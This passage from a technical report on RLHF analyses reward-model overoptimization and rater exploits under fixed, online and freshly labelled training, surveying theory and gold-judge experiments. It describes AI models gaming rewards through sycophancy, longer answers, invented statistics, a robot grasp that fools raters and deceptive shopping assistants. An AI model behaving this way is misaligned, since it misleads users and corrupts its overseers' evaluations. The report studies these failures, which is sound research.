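In arrangement B, the fixed comparisons are the sample, and the reward model provides information about them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines the closest parallel. Data scientists set some data aside to check a finished model, but then use the same data to choose between versions. After enough rounds, the chosen version does well on the holdout data partly by chance. The paper's remedy, Thresholdout, strictly limits what the holdout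 data reveals. If a version does about as well on the holdout data as on the training data, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the analyst receives a noisy estimate of its performance on the holdout data.

Reinforcement learning has no such protection, since it receives the reward model's exact score for every answer, and that score is the same every time. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after roughly $n$ questions. Against analysts with realistic computing power, however, a deterministic method can last for about $n^2$ questions by using cryptography to imitate random noise. So the reward model's lack of randomness matters less than the fact that nothing hides its errors.

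These theorems describe the worst case, in which the analyst is trying to find the sample's peculiarities. Reinforcement learning isn't designed to find them, although it does favour any answer whose score is too high. A reward model is also less flexible than a list of arbitrary averages. Dwork and colleagues note that if a sample is large enough to give accurate estimates for every function in some limited class, adaptive choices within that class do no harm. The theorems therefore show how repeated scoring can go wrong, but not how quickly it will.

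The standard remedy is to collect fresh data, which makes the new sample independent of the earlier answers. Arrangement C does this once per round. On this theory, the dangerous kind of adaptivity is in arrangement B, where training reuses one set of judgments millions of times.

But adaptive data analysis counts only one kind of error, the difference between the sample and the population. Here the population consists of all the judgments that raters would give, including their mistakes. It helps to split the reward model's score into three parts:

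$$\hat r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + e(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality, $b$ is the extra approval that comes from weaknesses the raters share, and $e$ is the reward model's error in predicting approval. A rater exploit has a high $b$, and a reward-model exploit has a high $e$. Fresh labels reduce $e$ but don't change $b$, however many the developer collects.

### Coverage

The error $e$ is usually small for answers like those the raters compared and can be large for others. Researchers describe this with coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by how many times more often a trained model might give some answer than the starting model does:

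$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

Global coverage requires this for every possible model $\pi$, so the starting model has to give every possible answer with probability at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires it only for models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, which is a much weaker condition.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their example has three possible answers, and the starting model gives only the first two. Suppose DPO learns rewards for those two that are each only $\beta/10$ too low. Their probabilities are then $e^{-0.1}$ times what they should be, and the remaining 10% or so goes to the third answer, which never appears in the data. This improves on the earlier three-answer example from Xu and colleagues, in which DPO's implied rewards could be wrong by any amount. As before, real language models give almost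 every string some tiny probability, so global coverage technically holds, but with a $C$ so large that the guarantee is useless.

Local coverage is enough for what Song and colleagues call online RLHF. If the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the starting model can raise the average score by at most $2R$. Any model that beats the starting model on the training objective therefore has a KL divergence from it of at most $2R/\beta$. The trained model's shortfall from the best model is then at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers. Song and colleagues warn that even the local $C$ can be very large.

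"Online" here means arrangement B, in which no one gives fresh labels. Song and colleagues leave methods that use fresh labels to future work, so the theorem compares A with B and has no direct bearing on C.

One of their experiments separates the effect of sampling even more clearly, by adding a KL penalty to DPO that is measured on new answers nobody labelled or scored. On the Reddit summary task, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44% to 51% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Some of the benefit credited to "online" training can therefore come from checking how far the model has drifted, without any new information about what people like.

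### Faster convergence with fresh labels

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study freshly collected labels. In each round of their method, the current model writes two answers to each of $n$ prompts, a labeller picks the better one, and DPO fits a new model to that batch, keeping the original model as the reference.

Their proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training can only reweight a fixed list of features $\phi$:

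$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}.$$

The best model must also have this form, for some $\theta^*$, and must give answers that vary enough in every feature. The proof also needs bounded rewards and a mild condition on how coverage worsens with distance from $\theta^*$. Neural networks don't satisfy the second assumption exactly, because training changes their features as well.

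Let $d_k$ be the distance from $\theta^*$ after $k$ rounds, and let $C(d)$ be the worst coverage of the best model by any model within distance $d$. (Kim and colleagues define coverage by how much the features vary in the sampled answers.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, one round gives

$$d_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(d_k)}{n}.$$

The coverage-improvement argument is that a model closer to the optimum produces more of the answers that help locate the optimum, so $C(d_k)$ falls and the next batch is more informative. A fixed dataset from the starting model keeps that model's coverage, however large the dataset becomes.

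To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, a method with fixed data needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, where $C$ is the initial coverage. A method with fresh labels needs a total on the order of the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is an upper bound on the initial distance. Suppose $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, the method with fixed data needs a million comparisons and the method with fresh labels needs about 39,000.

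Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, because coverage is multiplied by $1/\varepsilon^2$ in one case and only by a logarithm in the other. Both methods need a first batch of about $C$ comparisons, and neither can learn about kinds of answers that the starting model almost never gives.

Two rounds are enough, however, in a variant of the method that takes half of each batch from a set of questions designed in advance to cover all the features evenly. Well-chosen fixed questions can therefore remove much of the need for adaptivity, although it would be hard to design them for every prompt given to a real language model.

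The theorem also assumes that the labels reflect the preferences the developer wants. Kim and colleagues remark that the method otherwise converges to the labeller's preferences. When approval is the sum of quality $q$ and shared bias $b$, the method converges to the model that is best for $q+b$ rather than for $q$, so faster convergence also means reaching that model's exploits sooner.

### An exploit in one answer in a thousand

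The size of this effect depends on how rare the exploit is at first. The four-feature exploit described earlier had to be assembled in stages. Suppose instead that a single feature, such as an invented statistic, appears in 0.1% of the starting model's answers and adds $8\beta$ to raters' approval, and that all answers are equally good. Training multiplies the feature's probability by $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ relative to other answers, so its share in the best model is

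$$\frac{0.001 \times 2{,}981}{0.001 \times 2{,}981 + 0.999} \approx 75\%.$$

A fixed dataset of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 answers, of which about two have the feature. There is a 14% chance that none do.

When the KL penalty is weak, the exploit can take over the model's answers even if raters' preference for it is so slight that it barely shows in the data. According to Kim and colleagues, developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so a lead of $8\beta$ is between 0.08 and 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exploit then wins between 52% and 69% of its comparisons with ordinary answers. At 69%, it takes about 28 of these comparisons to put the result two standard errors from an even split, which means collecting about 14,000 fixed pairs. At 52%, it takes about 2,500 comparisons and 1.25 million pairs.

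The result of training against a frozen reward model depends on its estimate of the exploit's advantage:

| Estimated advantage | Exploit's share of answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| $4\beta$ | 5% |
| $8\beta$ (correct) | 75% |
| $12\beta$ | 99% |

With only two examples in the data, any of these estimates is possible. The developer has to keep the first estimate under B but can correct it with the next batch under C. If the first estimate is $4\beta$, about 100 of the next 1,000 pairs have exactly one answer with the feature. That is plenty to measure a 69% win rate, and the share then rises towards 75%. If the first estimate is $12\beta$, only about 12 of the next 1,000 pairs have exactly one answer with the feature, so fresh labels lower the share slowly.

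If the first estimate is zero, fresh labels may not help for a long time, because the exploit remains at 0.1% and each new batch is as unlikely as the last to reveal it. Once the exploit is common enough to measure, fresh labels move its share up or down towards the level that raters' approval supports.

### Seeking or avoiding uncertain answers

Some methods deliberately look for answers whose reward is uncertain, and others avoid them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) present both in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*. Let $L(r)$ measure how badly a reward function $r$ fits the comparisons, and let $V(r)$ be the value, according to $r$, of the best model that training could produce, relative to a baseline model. The reward function is then the one that minimises

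$$L(r) + \eta V(r) \quad\text{(pessimistic)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(r) - \eta V(r) \quad\text{(optimistic)}.$$

Many reward functions fit the data almost equally well and differ mainly on answers that the data barely cover. The pessimistic version picks one that gives those answers low rewards, so the trained model avoids them. This makes sense with fixed data, because nobody will check whether an unfamiliar answer deserves a high reward. The optimistic version picks one that gives unfamiliar answers high rewards, so the model produces them and people judge them. If people reject them, the next reward function is fitted to those judgments too and lowers their rewards.

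In the example above, a pessimistic method would probably leave the invented statistic at or below 0.1%, and would do the same to a rare kind of answer that was truly better. It would do little about an exploit that appears in a tenth of the data, because the raters' approval of it is no longer uncertain. Where ordinary fresh labelling would get stuck, an optimistic method produces the rare answer on purpose, and raters approve it. Optimism should therefore find both improvements and rater exploits sooner, while removing reward-model exploits.

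In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) combine fixed comparisons with optimistic exploration and prove that, in a simplified setting, this takes fewer comparisons than using either source alone. The fixed data show which kinds of answer need no further testing, so the new labels go to unfamiliar ones. Those may also be the answers on which nobody has yet checked the raters' reliability.

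Chen and colleagues' method also allows for a limited amount of labeling error. It adds an unknown disturbance $\xi_i$ to the $i$-th comparison, and its error bound grows with $\sqrt{\sum_i|\xi_i|/N}$ for $N$ comparisons. If a few careless raters cause the errors, the sum stays small and the bound shrinks as data accumulate. If all raters share a bias that adds 0.8 to one side in a tenth of comparisons, the sum is $0.08N$ and the bound never shrinks below a fixed level. The method handles length bias differently, by subtracting a penalty for each extra word or part of a word, which works because the developer has already identified this bias and can measure it directly.

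### How training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is probably the best-studied rater exploit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Taking averages under the formula for the best model, the change in the rate of sycophancy for a prompt is exactly

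$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. When training is weak (a large $\beta$), this reduces to having a higher average reward. When training is strong, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few very appealing sycophantic answers can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward. Sycophancy changes little if the starting model almost always agrees or almost never does, unless the difference in reward is very large.

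They then trace the reward back to the raters, using the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in each pair. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters and the data are unlimited, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

Weak training can reduce sycophancy even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of pairs (log-odds of 0.41), and 1% of the time in the rest, where the correction is excellent (log-odds of −4.6). The average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak training reduces sycophancy in this case.

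Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

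None of this requires adaptive questioning, because the reward is fixed throughout the analysis and the bias is already in the judgments. The result is still relevant to fresh labels because it assumes unlimited data, and fresh labels bring the reward model closer to what it would be with unlimited data for the answers the model now gives.

The choice of raters may matter more than the timing of their labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief in the prompt. A developer who collects fresh ratings from users about their own conversations would change both the schedule and the raters.

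### Comparing the arrangements at the same KL divergence

The 75% example compared reward models at the same $\beta$, but fixed and fresh data need to be compared at the same KL divergence. When there are only two kinds of answer, the difference then disappears. A frozen reward model that estimates the advantage at $4\beta$ would also produce 75% if the developer halved the penalty, and the KL divergence would be the same. Differences appear only when the exploit competes with other changes the model could make.

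The same covariance method gives a rough answer for that case. For weak training on one prompt, the average of any property $g$ changes by about $\text{Cov}(g,\hat r)/\beta$, and the KL divergence is about $\text{Var}(\hat r)/2\beta^2$. If approval is $q+b$, the approval gap is simply the rise in the average of $b$. Fixing the KL divergence at $\kappa$ and eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\text{approval gap} \approx \text{Cov}(b,\hat r)\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\text{Var}(\hat r)}}, \qquad \text{quality gain} \approx \text{Cov}(q,\hat r)\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\text{Var}(\hat r)}}.$$

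Suppose the reward model's error $e$ is unrelated to quality or bias. The error then adds to $\text{Var}(\hat r)$ but to neither covariance, so some of the permitted KL divergence is used for changes that people neither like nor benefit from. Removing the error multiplies both the approval gap and the quality gain by $\sqrt{1+\text{Var}(e)/\text{Var}(q+b)}$, which is about 1.4 if error accounts for half the variance in scores. In that case, C's approval gap and quality gain should both be up to 40% larger than B's, depending on how much of the error fresh labels remove.

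The comparison changes if the error is related to the bias. A reward model may miss a subtle exploit that raters fall for, so $e$ is low where $b$ is high. Fresh labels then correct the underestimate and widen the gap by more than they improve quality. But if raters slightly overvalue long answers and the reward model exaggerates that preference, $e$ is high where $b$ is high, and fresh labels can narrow the gap.

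## Experiments in which the simulated rater is right by definition

Testing these predictions on people would take many paid judgments, so researchers often replace the raters with a program. Gao and colleagues set the pattern for language models by using a large, fixed reward model, the gold judge, in place of people. The gold judge labels pairs of answers, and the researchers fit a smaller reward model to those labels and train the language model against it. The gold judge can also score the results at every stage of training, which would be far too expensive with human raters.

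These experiments treat the gold judge's verdict as the truth, so approval and quality are the same number. The previous section split a reward model's score into quality $q$, shared rater bias $b$ and the reward model's own error $e$. This design sets $b$ to zero, so the approval gap is zero however the language model behaves. The experiments can still clearly show exploits of the reward model, because the small reward model's score rises while the gold judge's score falls, but they can't show exploits of the rater. If a program that read the object's position from the simulator had judged the robot hand, it would have marked the fake grasp as a failure, and the experiment would not have revealed that the grasp fools people.

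Gold judges for text are usually reward models fitted to human comparisons, so they have probably absorbed some human weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers. A language model that exploits one of these weaknesses gets a higher gold score, and the experiment counts that as an improvement. It is therefore safest to read a gold score as the approval of one very consistent rater. These experiments can show which arrangement raises that approval most, but not how much of the rise would be real improvement if the rater were a person.

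### Collecting every label at the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues directly tested whether the timing of labels matters. They trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. In some of the experiments, another program acted as the rater. It compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and preferred the one that earned more of the hidden score.

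Normally the system collected some comparisons from an untrained agent (a quarter of the total in the robot tasks) and the rest during training, at a gradually falling rate. For one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start. The robot tasks used 700 comparisons under either schedule. The Atari games used 5,500 under the normal schedule and 5,000 under the other. Because the totals are so close, timing must explain most of the difference in results.

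Agents did poorly when all the labels came first. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour changed after the labels stopped. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and hardly any won. Under the normal schedule, later clips show the agent returning the ball, and the labels can distinguish a winning shot from a long rally.

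This is good evidence that fresh labels remove reward-model exploits, and unlike most later work, it keeps the number of labels almost constant. But the benefit is probably smaller for language models. The agents began with random behaviour that had to change a great deal, whereas a language model gives passable answers before preference training starts, so its first batch of labels covers much more of its later behaviour.

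The experiments also compared ways of choosing which clips to ask the rater about. The standard system picked the clips on which several reward models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random, so asking about uncertain cases isn't always an efficient way to learn what a rater wants.

The simulated rater was a reasonably good substitute for people. On most of the Atari games, labels from human contractors worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Those games have an objective score and the clips were short and easy to judge, so little in them could mislead a person.

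### New answers without new labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training of language models. They used four public collections of human comparisons: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For each collection, they trained a gold judge with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel every pair. The language models and the smaller reward models had 770 million parameters.

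Both kinds of training used the same loss, a relative of DPO called IPO. With $h(y)$ again standing for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, and leaving aside differences in how papers write the constants, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]-1\big)^2\Big].$$

Widening the margin between the two answers always lowers DPO's loss a little, while IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of exactly $1/\beta$. Offline training used pairs from the relabelled dataset. In online training, the current model wrote both answers and the reward model picked the winner. At 32 pairs a step for 4,000 steps, the reward model labelled 128,000 pairs.

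The reward model had learned from the same relabelled pairs that the offline method used, and the gold judge labelled nothing new during the main online runs. In this report's terms, the experiment compares arrangement A with arrangement B and does not include C. Tang and colleagues stress that both methods start from the same information about preferences, because this makes the result surprising.

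On all four datasets, the gold judge's approval first rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. The online models generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset, with the largest advantages on summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so the comparison, if anything, favoured offline training.

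They then tested several explanations, including that online training covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them offline. In their original order, the pairs would have reproduced the online run. In random order, they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The timing of each pair seems to matter, perhaps because a model learns most from a comparison when it is already likely to write similar answers. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

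Tang and colleagues also tested whether the fixed answers were too poor. They took pairs of answers from the finished online model, had the gold judge label them, and trained the starting model on those pairs. It improved only slightly, even though a much better model had written its training data. Pairs that included at least one answer from the starting model worked better. This experiment is relevant to arrangement C because the labels were new and correct by definition, but were for answers that the model in training rarely gave. Fresh labels probably help most when they are for the model's own answers.

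A third explanation was that offline models are worse at recognising good answers. The change in a model's probabilities implies a preference between any two answers, so researchers can check how often it agrees with the gold judge. Offline models agreed on 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs, while online models agreed on less than half and still wrote better answers. The separate reward model was more accurate than either, but its accuracy on the online model's answers declined during training as those answers became less like the ones in its data. The theory of coverage predicts this growth in the error $e$.

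The gap between online and offline training also persisted in most cases when Tang and colleagues used a loss that only trains the model to imitate the better answer in each pair. With that loss, however, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training, so the range of answers may be enough to explain the gap in that case. The gap narrowed only slowly as the language models grew, up to 11 billion parameters.

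### Over-optimization in DPO and similar methods

The offline models' approval also rose and then fell, even though they had no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the same pattern for DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, on Reddit summaries. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, most runs reached their best win rate after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, declined little or not at all under IPO.

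The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, which also describes these methods, is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each set-up. The gain is largest at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and has vanished by the time $d$ is $e$ times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. A plain quadratic in $d$ fits the DPO results about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

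Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so models must also overdo something other than length. Developers would find it hard to tell from the training statistics when to stop, because neither the loss nor a model's accuracy at predicting preferences was closely related to its win rate, except that larger models under IPO did better on both.

People labelled the training pairs in this experiment and GPT-4 judged the results, so it isn't strictly a gold-judge experiment. Some of the decline could come from disagreement between the human labellers and GPT-4. But Tang and colleagues used the same judge for labelling and evaluation and still saw their offline models decline, so disagreement can't be the whole explanation. Quality can fall after too much training even in arrangement A, where training makes no queries, so such a fall is not by itself a sign of adaptive questioning.

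### Sampling against a good or a bad reward model

Tang and colleagues credit most of the online advantage to sampling from the current model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the separate reward model also matters. Their gold judge started from Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and labelled pairs from one of Anthropic's datasets. They compared offline DPO with iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the current model on those pairs. They ran three rounds, each on a different third of the prompts. The reward model was trained on the fixed pairs and never changed, so this too is arrangement B.

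To separate the effects, they designed an offline method called DP3O. It fits a reward model to the fixed pairs and then uses the model's predictions to soften the labels on the same pairs. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a probability $\hat p$ of winning, DP3O trains the language model towards

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

instead of towards certainty. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat p = 0.6$, for example, the target is 0.8. The language model therefore learns from the reward model without writing any new answers.

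Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment after flipping some of the gold judge's labels at random. The table gives win rates for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset. The gold judge picked the winner of each comparison.

| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
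| Offline DPO | 63% | 49% | 38% |
| DP3O, offline | 68% | 60% | 40% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41% | 41% | 19% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 62% | 44% | 13% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 73% | 54% | 11% |

With no labels flipped, DP3O closes about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. A difference of nearly 5 points remains between DP3O and iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call their performance comparable. Sampling new answers presumably accounts for much of that difference, so both the sampling and the separate reward model seem to matter.

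The reward model may do better partly because it has less room to memorise mistakes. It uses a single small layer to turn its internal representation of an answer into one number, while DPO's implied reward depends on the probability of every word. When Zhang and colleagues trained both on randomly flipped labels, DPO's implied reward could memorise all of them, while the separate reward model did no better than guessing.

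Heavy label noise reverses the ranking, putting offline DPO ahead of iterative DPO. If the gold judge prefers an answer with probability $p$, flipping a share $\epsilon$ of the labels changes this to $\tfrac12 + (1-2\epsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. A 70% preference becomes 58% at the lower noise level and 52% at the higher one, which leaves the reward model very little to learn from. At that higher level, iterative DPO did worse with each round and its average gold reward ended well below the starting model's, while offline DPO still made a small gain.

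Random flips don't favour any particular kind of answer, so this was a failure of the reward model and not a rater exploit. With a good reward model, the same repeated sampling gave the best result in the table.

### How often the answers need refreshing

"Semi-online" schedules fall between fixed answers and completely fresh ones because they refresh the answers periodically. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of training steps between refreshes. They used ordinary chat prompts, where a frozen reward model chose the best and worst answers, and mathematics problems, where a program checked each final answer against the correct one.

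| Steps between refreshes | Accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems | Win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Never refreshed | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Training too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| 5 | Not tested | 60.7% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 60.1% |

Refreshing the answers helped a lot, but refreshing them at every step was no better than every five or ten steps. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling does no harm. The same seems to hold in at least one commercial setting, a video-search system described in *CoRe* (2026). Its developers retrain it weekly, reusing each set of preference pairs for a whole phase of training, and report that their experience agrees with earlier findings on semi-online training.

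These schedules are still much faster than a team of human raters could match. The chat runs lasted 1,500 steps, so even a refresh every ten steps means 150 batches of new answers. The results don't show that five or ten rounds of human labelling would be nearly as good as continuous labelling, but they do suggest that more frequent refreshes eventually stop helping.

On the chat task, answers grew longer over time, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher. To counter this, they used a length-adjusted score to choose which version of the model to keep, and the AlpacaEval figures also correct for length. Training on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The model may have lost skills that the reward model didn't test, so this needn't be an exploit, but it shows how a score can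 rise while a skill it doesn't measure declines.

The mathematics runs come closer to arrangement C, because the checking program judged every new batch and was almost never wrong. A rater that compares the result with the correct answer leaves little room for an exploit. For human raters, the nearest equivalent would be an answer key, and tasks with an answer key don't need preference data.

### Does cautious offline training make later exploits worse?

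Developers can also train on fixed data first and then sample against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stronger KL penalty in the first stage makes the second stage less safe. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model using DPO at three penalty strengths, then trained each version against a frozen group of reward models while tracking its accuracy on school-level mathematics problems. Their measure of exploitation rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146.

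The evidence for this is weak. Three numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The proposed explanation is that a strong penalty makes the model's answers less varied, but the measured variety (entropy) was nearly the same in all three cases, between about 0.81 and 0.82. The paper's formal proposition is that entropy falls as the penalty rises, but its proof leads to the opposite conclusion.

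The measure is also unreliable. It divides the reward model's score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts one from the other, and adds up only the positive differences. The difference was negative for most of training, and with the weakest penalty it reached minus three million, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero. The claim could still be true, but this experiment gives little reason to believe it.

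### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied arrangement C itself. Their gold judge had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The language model was small, with 410 million parameters, and the reward models were smaller still, with 70 million in the main experiments and 160 million in others. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

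1. The latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold judge picked the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers fitted a new reward model, using the new labels, the old ones or a mixture.
4. They trained a language model against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

The KL penalty was very weak, at 0.0001, so the language models could move extremely far from their starting point. Wolf and colleagues repeated nearly every version eight times with different random seeds.

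After one round, which amounts to arrangement B, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and eventually fell below zero. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence in every version that restarted the language model from its original state. At a given KL divergence, the gold score rose with each round, and the reward model's scores came closer to the gold judge's. The gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

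The theory predicts this result when fresh labels remove the error $e$. The result also shows that C can raise a judge's approval more than B at the same KL divergence.

However, a KL divergence of 200 is very large; the invented four-feature exploit described earlier needed only about 9.2. Careful developers try to avoid divergences this large, and they can prevent the worst of the collapse without any new labels by stopping training early or using a stronger penalty.

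Average scores also show only part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the reward model's and the gold judge's scores. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. Training favours the highest-scoring answers, so errors at the top of the range matter more than errors near the average.

### Why later labels may come too late

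The most reliable version restarted training from the original language model in each round and used only the improved reward model. Carrying the trained language model forward worked much worse. It over-optimized in both of the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, although new labels kept coming.

Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's answers. A model that has settled on one kind of bad answer seldom produces anything better for the gold judge to prefer. They also tried a compromise, blending the trained model with the model from the start of the round. The blended model improved steadily on average, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong still didn't recover.

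Fresh labels can therefore correct a reward model without undoing its effects on the language model. The usual argument for continuous feedback is that people will notice bad behaviour and mark it down, but this works only if the language model can still behave differently. Restarting avoids the problem, but it discards progress and limits how much the language model can improve from one round to the next.

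Wolf and colleagues also connect the process to a theory of predictions that change what they predict. They call a reward model "performatively stable" if training a language model against it, collecting labels on that model's answers and refitting gives the same reward model. Repeated rounds converge steadily to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the language model's answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, so convergence isn't guaranteed. Even a stable reward model would include any weakness that the judges shared.

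### More labels, or labels on newer answers?

By the fourth round, the gold judge had supplied 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, so adaptivity may deserve only part of the credit. Wolf and colleagues didn't set out to separate the two, but their different ways of combining the labels give some evidence:

| Labels used to fit the reward model | Number | Result at high KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 1,000 | Gold score collapses |
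| Latest round only | 1,000 | No collapse |
| A sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | No collapse, slightly better than the latest round only |
| All labels from all four rounds | 4,000 | No collapse, and the best scores overall |

The reward model fitted only to the latest labels did much better than the first-round model, although each learned from 1,000 comparisons and the language model started from the same original state in both cases. The main difference was whose answers were labelled, so labels on newer answers were more useful. Pooling all the labels worked better still. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of data, but pooling also gives the reward model a wider range of answers.

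The comparison isn't quite fair to fixed data. The latest 1,000 labels were for answers from a language model that earlier labels had helped to train, so the whole process still used 4,000. A developer with a budget of 4,000 labels would want to compare four rounds of 1,000 with 4,000 labels on the original model's answers. Wolf and colleagues didn't test the second option. Christiano and colleagues kept the totals nearly equal, but their agents started from random behaviour.

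The missing comparison would be easy to run. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on a single graphics processor to run all four rounds once, and a simulated judge can label another 3,000 pairs at almost no cost. The comparison would show how much of the gain in approval comes from adaptivity, but testing whether that gain includes exploiting the rater's weaknesses requires a judge that can be wrong.

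## Experiments in which the simulated rater can be misled

A simulated rater can make mistakes if it sees less than the researchers do. Suppose a language model plays a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution and has to ask a chatbot which ones have it. The shopper's satisfaction depends on what the chatbot claims, but the researchers have the list of real features and can check what the shopper bought. They can therefore measure approval and quality separately and detect a rater exploit as a difference between the two, which isn't possible in gold-judge experiments.

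### A shopping assistant that knows more than the shopper

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built this kind of shop in *RLHS*, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Each shopper considers three products of one type, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has a table of these features, in which some values may be missing. The shopper can't see the table and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.

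Liang and colleagues collected preferences from a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that played the shopper. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, chose a product or bought nothing, and judged which shop's service was more satisfactory. With "immediate" feedback, the shopper made this judgment before finding out whether the product met the requirement. They collected 10,000 comparisons and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants.

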